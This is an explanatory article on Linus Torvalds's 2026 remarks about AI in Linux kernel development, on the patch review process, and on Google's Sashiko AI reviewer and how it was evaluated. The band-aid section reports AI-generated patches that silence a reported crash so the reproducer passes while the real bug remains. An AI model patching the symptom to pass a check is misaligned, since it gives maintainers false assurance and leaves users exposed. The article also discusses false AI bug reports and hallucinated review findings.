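# Linus Torvalds on AI in Linux kernel development: useful for review, dependent on human experts

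## How changes get into the Linux kernel

Linus Torvalds created the Linux kernel and still leads its development. At Open Source Summit India in July 2026, he said that AI helps the project but that people who know the code must correct AI-generated patches and bug reports. The French site Developpez.com reported in *Linus Torvalds s'exprime sur la plus-value de l'IA dans le noyau Linux* that he rates AI higher for reviewing code than for writing it.

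The kernel is the part of an operating system that divides processor time and memory among programs and controls the hardware. Linux runs on most of the world's servers and, inside Android, on most of its phones, so a mistake in the kernel can crash or expose many machines. AI here means a large language model (LLM), a system trained on text and code that can write and analyse both. How much an LLM can help depends largely on how the project decides which changes to accept. That process predates LLMs and consists mostly of people reviewing each other's changes by email.

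### From an author's email to Torvalds's tree

Kernel developers call a proposed change a patch. It lists the lines to remove and the lines to add, under a message that explains the reason. Suppose a developer's laptop crashes whenever she unplugs a USB wireless adapter. She traces the crash to the adapter's driver, which reads from a block of memory just after releasing it to the kernel. Her patch reorders two steps so that the driver stops using the memory before releasing it. *How the development process works*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes the route her patch would take, and includes the caveat that its account is somewhat idealised.

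She cannot put the patch into the kernel herself. A file called MAINTAINERS lists who looks after each part of the kernel and which mailing list its developers read, and she emails the patch to that list. The general list, linux-kernel, can carry 500 messages a day and is a poor place to find someone who knows one particular driver. Developers reply by email, with their comments under the quoted lines of code. If somebody notices that the new order leaves a different gap, she sends a second version, and perhaps a third. A minor fix can get through this process quickly, but large or controversial changes have taken years.

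She has to convince a maintainer, a developer who decides which patches enter one subsystem, or part of the kernel, such as networking, memory management or video devices. Most maintainers keep their own copy of the source code, called a tree. When the wireless maintainer accepts the patch, it becomes a commit, a change recorded in the history of that maintainer's tree. The networking maintainers then pull the commit into their own tree, along with work from other network developers. Another tree, linux-next, combines the subsystem trees ahead of time so that testers can see where two groups' changes conflict.

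The commit then goes from the networking tree to Torvalds, the only person who can merge anything into the official version, or mainline. He looks closely at some commits, but he usually trusts the subsystem maintainers not to send him bad patches, and they trust the maintainers below them. Kernel developers call this the chain of trust, and it rarely has more than two or three links.

Torvalds spends his time merging other people's work. He picked only 112 of the more than 9,500 patches in Linux 2.6.38, a version from 2011, himself. That count is old, but it fits how he describes himself now. Briefly's *What Linus Torvalds really thinks about AI and software development* quotes him as saying, "For the last almost 20 years, I've not been a programmer"; he called himself a technical lead and maintainer. According to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on Rust, C, Bugs, and AI Patch-Checking Tools*,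 he said in July 2026 that the only two tools he really uses are email and Git, the program that stores the kernel's history, and that he works "with people, not tools".

Torvalds still writes some code. Jonathan Corbet of LWN, a news site that covers the kernel, counts the contributions to every release. In *Development statistics for the 7.0 kernel*, Corbet (2026) listed Torvalds among the developers who had changed the most lines, with nearly 16,000, and called it a "rare appearance". Those lines came from one round of changes to an interface for allocating memory. Most of what Torvalds sees of AI-written patches has already passed through a maintainer, and for the rest he depends largely on what maintainers tell him.

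### The lines that go with a patch

Below its explanation a patch carries a few short lines that developers call tags. Every patch needs a Signed-off-by line with the name and email address of the person sending it. With this line the sender agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text in the project's guide for contributors, Linux kernel documentation's *Submitting patches*. The author of the wireless patch certifies one of three things:

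- she wrote the code, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the licence stated in the file;
- she built it on earlier work whose licence allows her to do so;
- somebody else who had certified the same passed it to her, and she has not modified it.

She also accepts that the record of her contribution, including her name, stays public indefinitely. The project adopted the certificate in 2004, while the company SCO was suing IBM for allegedly copying code into Linux. The licence matters because all kernel code must be compatible with the GPL, as the Linux kernel documentation's *Introduction* explains. The GPL lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, provided they pass on the same freedoms.

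Each maintainer who forwards the patch adds another Signed-off-by line, so the finished commit shows who handled it. The line concerns the right to submit the code and doesn't guarantee that the code works. Reviewers use a separate Reviewed-by tag to state that they have studied the patch and found no remaining fault that should keep it out. Linux 7.0 introduced the Assisted-by tag for disclosing the use of AI or analysis tools. A person must still sign off on the patch and take responsibility for the code, even if a tool wrote it.

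Since the wireless patch repairs a bug, it should also have a Fixes tag, which gives the identifier and title of the commit that introduced the bug. To find that commit, the author has to search the driver's history for the change that made it release the memory too early. Corbet (2025) points out in *Some 6.16 development statistics* that the tag helps people decide whether to copy a repair into older versions of the kernel. If the faulty commit first appeared in version 6.12, then 6.11 does not need the repair, unless someone copied the faulty commit there too.

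Corbet also used the tags to see how long bugs survive. In Linux 6.16, 259 commits fixed bugs introduced in 6.15, the previous version. Another 16 fixed bugs older than the kernel's Git history, which begins in 2005, so some bugs got past the original reviewers and went unnoticed for two decades. The tags can also provide test cases for AI reviewers. Each tag links a faulty commit to its fix, so a researcher can give an AI reviewer the faulty commit and check whether it finds the bug that people missed.

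### The release cycle

Torvalds takes in new work during the merge window, roughly the first two weeks after each release. The window for Linux 7.2 opened on 14 June 2026 with the release of 7.1, according to LWN's *The first half of the 7.2 merge window*. By the time it closed on 28 June, he had merged 13,412 commits, according to LWN's *The rest of the 7.2 merge window*. That is more than 950 a day, faster than anyone can read code, so the system depends on maintainers to collect and check the patches in the preceding weeks.

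The window ends when Torvalds publishes the first release candidate, or rc1. Another candidate follows about once a week, each a test version for people to run on their own machines. From rc1 on, he accepts little except fixes. Developers worry most about regressions, cases where something that used to work has stopped working. A patch that causes one has a good chance of being removed before the release. With seven candidates, the cycle lasts nine weeks, a length Corbet (2024) called typical in *Some 6.9 development statistics*; an eighth candidate makes it ten. Cycles still lasted nine to ten weeks in July 2026, according to *'I'm not a programmer' anymore*, a report on Torvalds's appearance in India.

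A new feature that misses the merge window has to wait for the next cycle, but the wireless patch fixes a crash, so it doesn't have to wait. Networking maintainers keep fixes for the version in testing separate from work for the next version, and those fixes can go into one of the weekly release candidates.

Few people run the newest kernel, however, so the fix must also reach older versions. After each release, a stable team led by Greg Kroah-Hartman publishes updates that contain selected fixes. To qualify, a patch must fix a significant bug and already be in mainline. Linux 5.2, for instance, received 21 such updates between July and October 2019, and some versions get support for much longer. A faulty fix can reach older kernels the same way, which is one reason for maintainers to be careful with patches that look small and harmless.

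### Why reviewers' time is scarce

Far fewer people can judge a patch than can send one, which takes only an email account. To be sure that a change to the wireless driver is correct, a reviewer has to know which of the driver's functions can run at the same time, what else might still be using the memory, and what the adapter does at the moment somebody unplugs it. People mostly learn this by working on the code for years. According to the Linux kernel documentation, most maintainers also have day jobs, so contributors may have to wait for a reply.

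Linux 7.3, which came out on 18 October 2026, contained 18,765 commits from 3,021 developers, 807 of whom had never contributed before, according to Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage*. Over a cycle of nine or ten weeks, that is roughly 270 to 300 accepted changes a day. Maintainers also handled the patches they rejected and earlier versions of the ones they accepted. First-time contributors probably need a disproportionate share of attention, since a maintainer has no past work of theirs to go by and may have to explain the project's conventions. Jakub Kicinski, a networking maintainer, wrote of his subsystem during that cycle, "We are completely overwhelmed, of course."

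A small group also does a large part of the reviewing. Corbet found that 54% of commits in Linux 7.0 had Reviewed-by tags. The release had more than 2,300 contributors, but the top fourteen reviewers on his list supplied about a fifth of those tags. The maintainer who accepted a commit without the tag may well have checked it without saying so, but that one busy person may have been its only reviewer.

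Maintainers were protecting their time long before LLMs. The kernel's own guide warns beginners against patches that correct spelling or minor style issues, because the noise distracts everyone else. LLMs make patches and bug reports much easier to produce but don't by themselves make them easier to check. They can also be used for checking, which might relieve overworked maintainers. Whether LLMs save maintainers more time than they take up depends on the jobs people give them.

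### Four jobs for AI

"Reviewing" and "writing" are rather coarse categories for LLM use in kernel development. An LLM can review a proposed patch, look for bugs in code already in the kernel, write a fix for a known bug, or write new code. One person may use the same model for several of these tasks, but they place different demands on the model and on the people who receive its output, and success at one is weak evidence of success at another.

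An LLM that reviews a newly posted patch returns comments, and none of its output needs to enter the kernel. If it raises a false alarm, the author or maintainer loses time working out that the comment is wrong. If it misses a bug, the human reviewers are no worse off than without it, unless they read less carefully because a machine has also read the patch. The author is still working on the code at this stage and can correct it before anyone depends on it. Torvalds said in July 2026 that he thought many maintainers were starting to use AI tools to check patches.

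A model can look for bugs in existing code without starting from a patch. It searches source files that may have gone untouched for years and produces a report. The age of some bugs in Corbet's count shows that old code still has bugs to find. But each report adds unplanned work, because someone who knows the code has to establish whether the bug is real. Dismissing a false positive (a reported bug that turns out not to be one) can take as long as confirming a real bug. A reproducer, a small program or procedure that triggers the bug on demand, settles much of the question at once. If the report doesn't include one, the maintainer has to do that work.

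When an LLM writes a fix, its output is itself a patch and has to go through full review. Such a patch can remove the symptom but leave the cause in place. Given the crash log from the wireless adapter, an LLM might add a check just before the failing line that stops the function if the device has gone. The laptop no longer crashes, and a reproducer for that crash no longer triggers it. But the driver still releases the memory too early, and sooner or later another function will read it. Torvalds complained about such "mindless band-aid" patches in Mumbai, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on AI, Junk Patches, Humans, and Godzilla*. To catch one, a reviewer has to work out the real cause independently, which is most of the work of writing the fix.

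New code, such as a driver for hardware that Linux does not yet support, fixes no known bug, so it cannot be tested first by checking whether the bug is gone. Someone has to decide whether the design is right and whether the kernel should have the feature at all. The author should remain responsible for the code after it is merged, which is difficult for someone who never fully understood it. If the author stops working on it, the maintainer has to take it over. Torvalds does use LLMs to write new code, but for prototypes in his own toy projects, where he can throw the result away.

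## What Torvalds said in Mumbai in July 2026

Torvalds gave the Mumbai talk on 16 June 2026. The press coverage appeared in July, and It's FOSS's *Linus Torvalds Spent Years Dismissing AI, Only to Vouch for It*, a chronology of his views, dates the talk itself to that month. Open Source Summit India's schedule entry, *Linus Torvalds, Creator of Linux & Git, in Conversation with Dirk Hohndel* (2026), lists him for 35 minutes on the first morning of a two-day conference. Linux 7.1 had come out two days earlier, so the merge window for 7.2 had just opened.

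Torvalds dislikes giving talks and prefers to answer questions on stage from Hohndel, a friend. Hohndel runs DH Consulting and used to be chief open source officer at the software company VMware. *Dirk and Linus discuss AI and kernel development* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that the two held their 30th such conversation in May 2026. AI has come up in several of them since 2023, so it is fairly easy to see how Torvalds's answers have changed.

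Most of the direct quotations from Torvalds's Mumbai talk come from the technology site ZDNet, whose reports Slashdot excerpted. *I Went to Open Source Summit India* (Vaghela, 2026), a set of notes by a developer in the audience, mostly paraphrases him.

### Productivity, minus the junk

Torvalds had once said that LLMs might make programmers ten times as productive. In Mumbai he withdrew the figure as "not scientific" and said, more crudely, that he had made it up. He now made a much weaker claim, quoted by Slashdot, that AI had reached the point "where hopefully it creates more productivity than it takes away".

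The first estimate measures one programmer's output, while the second also counts the time other people lose. Suppose a developer used to send two good patches a month and now, with an LLM, sends twenty, of which five are good. By her own count, she is ten times as productive. The project gets three more good patches a month, but its maintainers have to work out which fifteen to reject.

Even the first kind of estimate is hard to make by feel. According to Vaghela, a speaker in another session at the summit said that developers using AI felt 20% faster but were measurably 20% slower. Vaghela does not name the study or the models, and such figures go out of date quickly, so they are a poor guide to the tools of mid-2026. Still, they suggest that a programmer's own impression of a speed-up is weak evidence, and Torvalds had offered his 10X figure without any measurement.

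He also said that until early 2026 the kernel project saw more junk from LLMs than useful code. This too was an impression, and he gave no counts. It fits what he told Hohndel in May, that kernel development had been steady for about 20 years until "about half a year ago, things changed" and the number of commits rose. By his account, then, volume increased around November 2025 and quality improved a few months later.

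### The cost of a false report

Torvalds was harsher about machine-generated bug reports, which he called potentially "a huge drain on resources" because people can spend a lot of effort finding out that one is untrue. It's FOSS says this takes hours for a single report. That seems plausible, but Torvalds gives no figure in his quoted remarks.

Checking an LLM's bug report can take a lot of time. If the report claims that two functions in a driver can free the same block of memory twice when they run at the same time, a maintainer can confirm the bug by finding one sequence of events in which this happens. But to dismiss it, she has to rule out every such sequence, which may mean tracing each call to either function until she finds the lock that stops them from running at the same time. If the LLM missed that lock, its report will probably be as convincing as a correct one.

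Torvalds said that most of the good reports had required more than just the LLM. In Vaghela's account, someone had reviewed and cleaned up the model's output, then dealt with the maintainers in person. That is why Torvalds wants the person who ran the model to suggest a patch and stay available for questions.

Vaghela recalls Torvalds saying that AI-assisted coding had led to many last-minute merge requests, which he held over for the next release. Torvalds had already complained in May about a release candidate enlarged by trivial fixes, many of them from AI-assisted bug hunting, and had promised to be "a bit more hardnosed".

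### A band-aid patch and a proper fix

Torvalds said that many AI-generated patches leave a bug "waiting in the hallway to hit you in another place". The following illustration does not come from the kernel.

A USB device sends its driver a name, together with the length of that name. The function `receive_name()` stores both without checking the length. Two other functions, `show_name()` and `save_name()`, later copy the name into a space of 64 bytes. If a device sends a name of 200 bytes, the copy runs past the end of that space and overwrites whatever lies next to it in memory. Somebody reports a crash in `show_name()`. A band-aid patch adds two lines there, marked with plus signs:

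```
 void show_name(struct device *dev)
 {
     char buf[64];
+    if (dev->name_len > 64)
+        return;
     memcpy(buf, dev->name, dev->name_len);
```

The reported crash no longer happens, and a reproducer that calls `show_name()` runs without trouble. But `save_name()` still copies 200 bytes into a space for 64, and somebody may write a third function next year that does the same. A proper fix refuses the bad length when it arrives:

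```
 int receive_name(struct device *dev, struct message *msg)
 {
+    if (msg->len > 64)
+        return -EINVAL;
     dev->name_len = msg->len;
```

Both patches add two lines, and both are valid C, the language of most of the kernel. By default, a patch shows only three unchanged lines on either side of a change, so a reviewer reading the band-aid won't see `receive_name()` or `save_name()` unless she opens the file. Even for the second patch, she needs to know something about the hardware that these lines don't show. If some legitimate devices have 100-byte names, the patch would stop them from working, and the driver needs a larger space instead.

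People write band-aid patches too. Torvalds's complaint shows that the problem is common enough to annoy him, but he did not say how often either people or LLMs write such patches.

It also complicates his request for a suggested patch with each bug report. A reporter can ask the same LLM for a fix, which leaves the maintainer with both a doubtful report and a doubtful patch to check. The request helps most when the reporter understands the bug well enough to defend the patch, and Torvalds did ask for a person who would go "back-and-forth" with the maintainers.

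### Prototypes and painful discoveries

Torvalds was more positive about prototyping with LLMs, even though the code is often unusable as it stands. Over the previous winter he had built AudioNoise, an audio effects tool. According to It's FOSS, he wrote part of the code himself, mostly in C, and used Google's AI programming tool Antigravity to write a Python visualiser. Torvalds can see if the visualiser draws a sound wave wrongly and ask Antigravity again, whereas a mistake in a kernel fix may show up only months later on somebody else's machine.

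Torvalds said that, in his experience, LLMs "have not been at that level yet" for kernel-level fixes. He writes little kernel code these days, so that experience probably comes mostly from patches other people sent. Within months, he was using AI on kernel patches of his own.

He welcomed LLMs as bug finders, despite what he had said about false reports. He said some of the bugs they had found were interesting "in a painful kind of way", especially security problems that reached the technology press two days later. But he was not inclined to blame the LLMs for finding them. He said the project was much better off knowing about such bugs, including those its developers should have found two decades ago.

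This is consistent with his complaint about the drain on resources. A real bug in the kernel exists whether or not anyone reports it, and an attacker with an LLM may find it too, so repairing it is worth the embarrassment. A false report takes up time without fixing anything. How useful LLMs are for finding bugs therefore depends heavily on the proportion of real to false reports, and on how much checking the sender does first. Torvalds gave no figures for either.

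When Hohndel asked about Rust, a programming language designed to prevent many memory errors, Torvalds replied that some of the kernel's recent high-profile bugs had been logic errors, Slashdot reports. Rust "does not think for you", he said. A function meant to check whether a user may open a file, for example, might look up the wrong user's permissions. If the function handles memory correctly, Rust's checks would accept it. A reviewer has to know what the function is for to notice the mistake.

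### Where "better for reviews" comes from

Developpez.com reports that Torvalds rates AI higher for reviewing code than for writing it. The headline of its article, *Linus Torvalds s'exprime sur la plus-value de l'IA dans le noyau Linux*, quotes him as saying yes to AI, provided that human experts correct the patches and bug reports it generates. ZDNet's quotations from the talk don't include that sentence. It reasonably summarizes what he said about band-aid patches and false reports, but the wording looks like Developpez.com's own.

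The comparison between reviewing and writing code comes from the article's summary and is also in Developpez's words. There, Developpez calls the Mumbai talk "une redite", a repetition, of positions Torvalds had taken before, including the view that AI is a better tool for reviewing code than for generating it. A reader who sees only the short version could easily take this older opinion for something he said on stage in India.

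In his answer about Rust, Torvalds said he was "much more excited about all the tools we have for verification of C", and mentioned automated patch verification and Sashiko, an AI system that reviews patches sent by email. He was comparing these tools with Rust, not with LLMs that write code. Many verification tools for C use no AI and instead apply fixed rules to the source code.

Still, the comparison is a fair inference. In Mumbai, Torvalds praised a tool that reviews patches and said that LLMs were not yet good enough to write kernel fixes. He had also made a similar comparison at Open Source Summit Japan in December 2025, when he told Hohndel that he was much less interested in AI for writing code than in AI that helps maintain it, for instance by checking patches.

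The short version leaves out the search for bugs in existing code, where his opinion was most divided. It also treats all code writing alike, although he found LLMs useful for prototypes and inadequate for kernel fixes. He praised automated review enthusiastically but briefly, giving no example of a bug the tools had caught and no estimate of how often they were wrong, so his remarks alone can't establish that AI reviews kernel code well.

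### From "90 percent marketing" to a useful tool

Torvalds was never opposed to AI-written code in principle. In December 2023, at an earlier summit in Japan, Hohndel asked whether he expected to see such code submitted to the kernel. Torvalds did expect it, and thought developers were perhaps sending in small amounts already. Hallucinations didn't trouble him much, because people make plenty of errors too. "I think we're doing just fine at making mistakes on our own," he said, according to It's FOSS.

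In 2024, Torvalds mostly scorned the publicity around AI. Brockmeier (2024) reported that in Seattle on 17 April he described kernel development as "calm and boring" and told anyone who wanted excitement to look elsewhere. PC Gamer's *Today's AI may just be 'autocorrect on steroids'* quotes him calling the rising hype "hilarious to watch" and joking that a model might replace him. He suggested waiting ten years before drawing conclusions. In Vienna later that year, he called the AI industry "90 percent marketing and 10 percent reality" and said he would mostly ignore it for the time being. But he also said real uses might emerge in about five years, around 2029.

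By November 2025 he had become more favorable. At Open Source Summit Korea he was "fairly positive" about vibe coding, in which someone describes a program to an LLM and largely accepts the code it returns. He recommended it to people learning to program, but not for work that matters. Vibe coding reminded him of typing in programs from computer magazines as a child, and he thought it could get people excited about things they might otherwise be unable to do.

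Early in 2026, Torvalds joined an argument on the kernel mailing list about what the project's documentation should say on AI. Lorenzo Stoakes, another kernel developer, wrote that low-quality LLM output, or "slop", was a growing problem, and that it was silly to treat LLMs as just another tool. Torvalds replied that Stoakes's position was the silly one. According to PC Gamer's *There is zero point in talking about AI slop*, he argued that there was "*zero* point" in discussing slop in the documentation because the people who send it won't label it. He did not deny that careless contributors existed, and in Mumbai he complained about their output at some length.

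In his May 2026 talk at Open Source Summit North America in Minneapolis, Torvalds added a comparison with compilers, the programs that translate source code into instructions a processor can run. He said that claims that AI had written "99 percent" of a project's code made him angry. He argued that compilers write practically all of every program by that standard, yet the people making these claims never credited them.

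The comparison with compilers works well as an argument about credit, because a programmer who uses a compiler still decides what the program should do, and so does one who uses an LLM with care. It is weaker on reliability. Programmers seldom read a compiler's output, because the compiler follows the rules of the language and is very rarely wrong. An LLM starts from a description in ordinary language, which leaves much unspecified, so somebody who knows the code has to check the result. Torvalds made much the same point in Mumbai four weeks later, when he talked about band-aid patches.

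Torvalds therefore still doubted the quality of AI output after he had stopped doubting that it was useful. On 14 July 2026, It's FOSS reports, he replied to a mailing-list thread about perceived anti-LLM sentiment in a post by the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports open-source projects. In the message, which Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that AI was "clearly a useful" tool, though he conceded that this might not have been so clear even a year earlier. This was about three years before the date he had suggested in Vienna. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds On Why AI Works For Him* (2026) reports that in October he told Hohndel at Open Source Summit Europe, "I actually really like using AI".

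## Sashiko, an AI system that reviews kernel patches

Torvalds praised Sashiko in Mumbai without giving any figures, but its developers and users have published quite a few. Roman Gushchin, an engineer on Google's Linux kernel team, announced the system on 17 March 2026 in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, after he and his colleagues had worked on it for several months. In *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026), he and Brewer, a Google vice president, argue that large open-source projects have always been limited by how fast people can review code, and that writing code faster doesn't help by itself.

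Sashiko is a program that fetches patches, sends them to an LLM with instructions and pieces of the surrounding code, and assembles the answers into a review. It can use models from several companies. Google runs the public service, which used Gemini 3.1 Pro when it opened.

### Chris Mason's review prompts

The system grew out of a set of prompts (written instructions for an LLM) that the kernel developer Chris Mason had published for anyone to use. Some apply to all kernel code and others to a single subsystem. A subsystem's prompt can supply facts that a model would have trouble working out from the source, such as which lock protects a particular list. Gushchin advised maintainers to keep these prompts short, writing that a few high-level points can help the model find more bugs and raise fewer false alarms, while lengthy documentation might do harm. In March, only some subsystems had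 good prompts, so review quality probably depended on which part of the kernel a patch changed.

AI review of kernel patches began before Sashiko. BPF, the subsystem that lets users load small programs into a running kernel, was already sending out AI reviews by email. Networking had run them on every submission during the Linux 7.0 cycle, while Mason improved the prompts. Gushchin's team added a multi-stage procedure that makes the model look at each patch from different angles.

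Google transferred ownership of the program to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports Linux and other open-source projects, but still pays for the computing behind the public service. By November 2026, that service was completing about 1,200 reviews a day across more than 100 mailing lists, according to *Google unveils Sashiko AI review tool for Linux kernel* (Mitchell, 2026).

### From the mailing list to a published finding

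Suppose the developer with the wireless adapter posts a first version of her patch that fixes the crash but introduces a new bug. If the adapter doesn't respond while the driver is shutting it down, the function returns early and never releases the memory. Sashiko collects the patch from the mailing list's public archive and applies it to a copy of the kernel source. It then gathers the functions she changed, the functions that call them and the definitions of the data they use.

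Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5*, the documentation for one version of the program, lists eleven stages. In the first seven, the model examines the patch with a different set of questions each time:

1. Is the purpose of the change sound, and would it break programs that rely on the kernel?
2. Does the code do what the message claims, without side effects that the message leaves out?
3. What happens along each path through the code, including the paths for failures?
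4. Does the code release all the memory it takes, once only and not too early?
5. Can functions that run at the same time corrupt each other's data, or wait for each other forever?
6. Could an attacker exploit the change, for instance to read past the end of a block of memory?
7. If the patch touches a driver, does it handle the hardware correctly?

The model should flag the early return in the wireless patch twice, once when it traces the paths for failures and once when it looks at memory. Stage eight merges such duplicates. In stage nine, Sashiko compares the remaining concerns with those that the model raised and then dismissed. One pass might have reported the leak while another dismissed it on the grounds that the calling function releases the memory. Sashiko keeps the concern only if the code supports it. Stage ten checks the remaining concerns, filters out false positives and estimates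 the severity of each problem. Stage eleven produces a polite email in the usual form of a kernel review.

Mitchell describes a somewhat different procedure for November 2026. A planning stage decides which specialist checks a patch needs and how much computation each should get. Up to seven checks run in parallel, and each returns its concerns and those it investigated and ruled out. A lead verifier reviews both lists, passes on bugs it can show directly in the code, and sends uncertain ones to separate agents, which examine each case at the places where the kernel calls the function in question. The prompts, the reasoning and the ruled-out bugs are public, so the author of the wireless patch could see why Sashiko had dropped a concern.

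Conffab's *Google Engineers Launch “Sashiko” For Agentic AI Code Review* (2026) reproduces the summary of one review from March. Sashiko reported a single problem in the patch and rated it high, the level below critical. The model read 1,795,946 tokens, the fragments of words in which LLMs process text, and wrote 2,506, or about 700 tokens read for each one written. It read far more than the patch contains because it requests more code as it investigates a possible problem, and each request usually resends everything it has read so far.

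A developer who commented on LWN in spring 2026 described receiving an AI review. It correctly pointed out an obvious case that the developer should have caught, but it also proposed some solutions that confused the developer. One account is weak evidence, but it fits the difference in Torvalds's remarks between finding a fault in kernel code and repairing it.

### The test on 1,000 known bugs

Gushchin used Fixes tags to identify the commits that introduced 1,000 recent bugs, then tested Sashiko on those commits. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of the bugs, or 53.6% according to the Linux Foundation's documentation. A couple of months earlier, the rate had been in the low 30s in percentage terms. Gushchin attributed the gain to better models, prompts and review stages.

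He didn't remove difficult cases from the set. It includes some build failures and performance problems that are very hard to spot by reading the code, so he doubts that any reviewer could reach 100%. He didn't say how many of the 1,000 bugs were of this kind, but if 150 were, Sashiko would have found 536 of the other 850, or 63%.

In the newest result, Mitchell reports, Sashiko used Gemini 4 Carbon and found 75.8% of nearly 1,000 historical bugs. It missed about 240, down from 464 earlier. In a test of this size, chance alone would shift the rate by only about three percentage points either way. But if Google used the same bugs as in March, their fixes had been public for months, and part of the gain could come from the newer model having seen some of them in training.

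The higher rate was also not available to everyone at first. At the end of October, Google was offering Carbon only to selected partners (O'Shei, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon pairs automated patching with exploits*). A maintainer running a private copy of Sashiko at that time would have had to use another model.

Google looked back at the 18 releases before Sashiko. On average, developers had to correct 3.4% of commits within two months of the merge, or 34 in every 1,000, Mitchell reports. If the bugs in those 34 commits resemble the ones in the test, Sashiko would have flagged 18 of the commits with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 26 with Carbon. These warnings only help if somebody acts on them before the merge.

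### Why human reviewers score zero

Gushchin's test can't show that Sashiko reviews patches better than people do, because it includes only bugs that had passed human review. Human reviewers therefore score zero on it, and the bugs they did catch are left out. The documentation nevertheless suggests that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level.

Suppose developers post patches with 3,000 bugs in them, and human reviewers catch 2,000 before the merge. The other 1,000 are discovered later and make up the test, where Sashiko finds 536. The test doesn't show how many of the first 2,000 Sashiko would have found. If it had found 1,800 of them, its total would be 2,336, more than the reviewers' 2,000. Its total would be only 1,736 if it had found 1,200. Someone could equally well build a test from the bugs that reviewers caught and Sashiko missed, and Sashiko would score zero on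 it.

The result is still useful to a project that plans to keep its human reviewers, because it estimates how much an AI reviewer would add to their work. Catching half of the bugs they miss is a lot. But the estimate can include only bugs that someone has since found and fixed.

### What false alarms cost

This test can't measure false positives either. Every commit in it contains a known bug, and if Sashiko reports anything else, a person has to work out whether it is real. Gushchin wrote that a vetted set of bug-free commits would help, because any bug reported in those would be a false positive.

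So far, limited manual checks put Sashiko's false-positive rate "well within 20% range", according to the Linux Foundation, with most of those cases in a grey zone. For instance, Sashiko might warn that a function will crash if it receives an empty list, when no code in the kernel ever passes it one. This isn't a current bug, but some maintainers would want a check anyway in case somebody later adds such a call. Mitchell quotes Torvalds as saying that even when Sashiko flags something that isn't a problem, "there's likely to be a reason for the question". Torvalds also said that some of its reports were "truly stellar".

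If 20% of findings are false, a developer who checks 100 of them will waste time on 20. She will lose five hours if each takes 15 minutes, or 20 hours if each takes an hour, which is quite possible when locks are involved. In return, she gets up to 80 correct findings, though Gushchin concedes that some are nitpicks.

As a crude estimate for the whole kernel, suppose half of the 1,200 daily reviews contain findings, with an average of 2.3 each. That would make 1,380 findings a day, 276 of them false. Dismissing the false ones at 15 minutes each would take 69 hours, roughly a working day for nine people. Hundreds of authors share this work, so it's probably bearable if most of the other 1,100 findings are useful. It would be much less bearable if all the reviews went to the maintainers.

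### Networking

The networking subsystem has the longest published record of AI review. In *netdev development stats for 7.0 (and some AI review thoughts)*, Kicinski (2026) looked back on the first development cycle in which every submission got an AI review. He was satisfied on balance. The AI caught many real problems, especially in error paths, the code that runs only when something has gone wrong. He estimated by eye from internal graphs that about 13% of the reviews were completely wrong or not worth reporting. Networking maintainers tried to screen the reviews before patch authors saw them, which protects the authors but gives the maintainers more work.

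Kicinski thought it had become harder to get code merged. The average patch series went through 2.24 versions, up from 1.96 in the previous cycle. Single patches averaged 1.32 versions, down from 1.37, so the extra work fell on larger submissions. The increase came in a single cycle with a winter break in the middle, and other things may have changed too. If the extra versions removed real bugs, the slower merging was justified.

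The main frustration was that the reviews varied from one run to the next. An author would fix every problem listed in the first review, post a second version, and receive complaints about code that had been there all along. Kicinski said this happened because an LLM can generate endless possible problems and checks them in a more or less random order until it stops.

If each run has an even chance of finding a certain bug, independently of earlier runs, then one run finds it 50% of the time, two runs 75% and three runs almost 88%. A developer who submits three versions of a series therefore gets a better check than any single review provides, which is useful, but the findings arrive over weeks, which is annoying. In reality the runs aren't independent, because a model that makes a mistake about a lock in one run will probably repeat it in the next. Mason reworked the networking reviewer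 to gather the relevant code in advance and divide the work among several agents, so that each run could cover more possibilities.

Using a second model helps with misunderstandings. In April 2026, networking's own copy of Sashiko ran on Claude, Anthropic's model, while Google's ran on Gemini. Kicinski (2026) wrote in *Recommended local LLM-assisted review for netdev submissions?* that the two found different things. Ideally he would have run all three major models and combined their results in another pass, but networking couldn't afford it. By August it could, because Meta was paying. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reports that networking now ran several leading models on each patch to filter out invented problems. Kicinski said this eliminated "some hallucinations".

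AI review did not relieve the maintainers enough. Kicinski called them completely overwhelmed in the same message in which he thanked Meta. Phoronix's *Linux 7.3 Network Changes Merged But Developers "Completely Overwhelmed" Due To AI/LLMs* attributes this to the volume of AI-generated changes, including many unimportant fixes. An AI reviewer can find faults in such a patch, but a maintainer still has to decide whether the kernel needs it. Kicinski also hoped to hand some clerical work to LLMs. He suggested that they might edit commit messages and perhaps apply patches that trusted people had already reviewed, according to a passage of his message quoted in a thread started by davidgerard, a critic of the plan.

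He worried most that AI reviews would discourage people from taking part. Human reviewing had declined slightly during the 7.0 cycle, and he hoped the AI wasn't the reason. That cycle also had about a fifth fewer commits, so the figures don't show whether AI caused the decline. If people review less because a machine has already commented, the bugs it finds have to be weighed against the ones those people would have found.

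### Memory management

Memory management developers disagreed over whether patch authors should have to answer Sashiko. On 19 March 2026, two days after the announcement, a developer posted patches to tidy up a helper function. According to LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review*, the discussion turned into an argument about review when Andrew Morton, who maintains the subsystem, proposed requiring authors to respond to Sashiko's comments. Lorenzo Stoakes and other maintainers under him objected.

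Morton reasoned that a developer's first duty is not to add bugs, and about 60% of Sashiko's reviews had identified real ones. Stoakes replied that this figure counted whole reviews, while patch authors have to deal with individual comments. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), an analysis by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux, extracted 466 findings from 204 memory-management reviews, or about 2.3 per review.

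At that rate, 100 reviews contain about 228 findings. If 60 of the reviews include at least one real bug, as few as 60 findings (26%) could be correct, or as many as 188 (82%) if everything in those 60 reviews was right and the other 40 contained one false alarm each. The high end would fit the documentation's estimate of under 20% false positives. The rule would be unbearable if the true share were near the low end. Morton's figure is compatible with both, so it can't be used to settle the argument.

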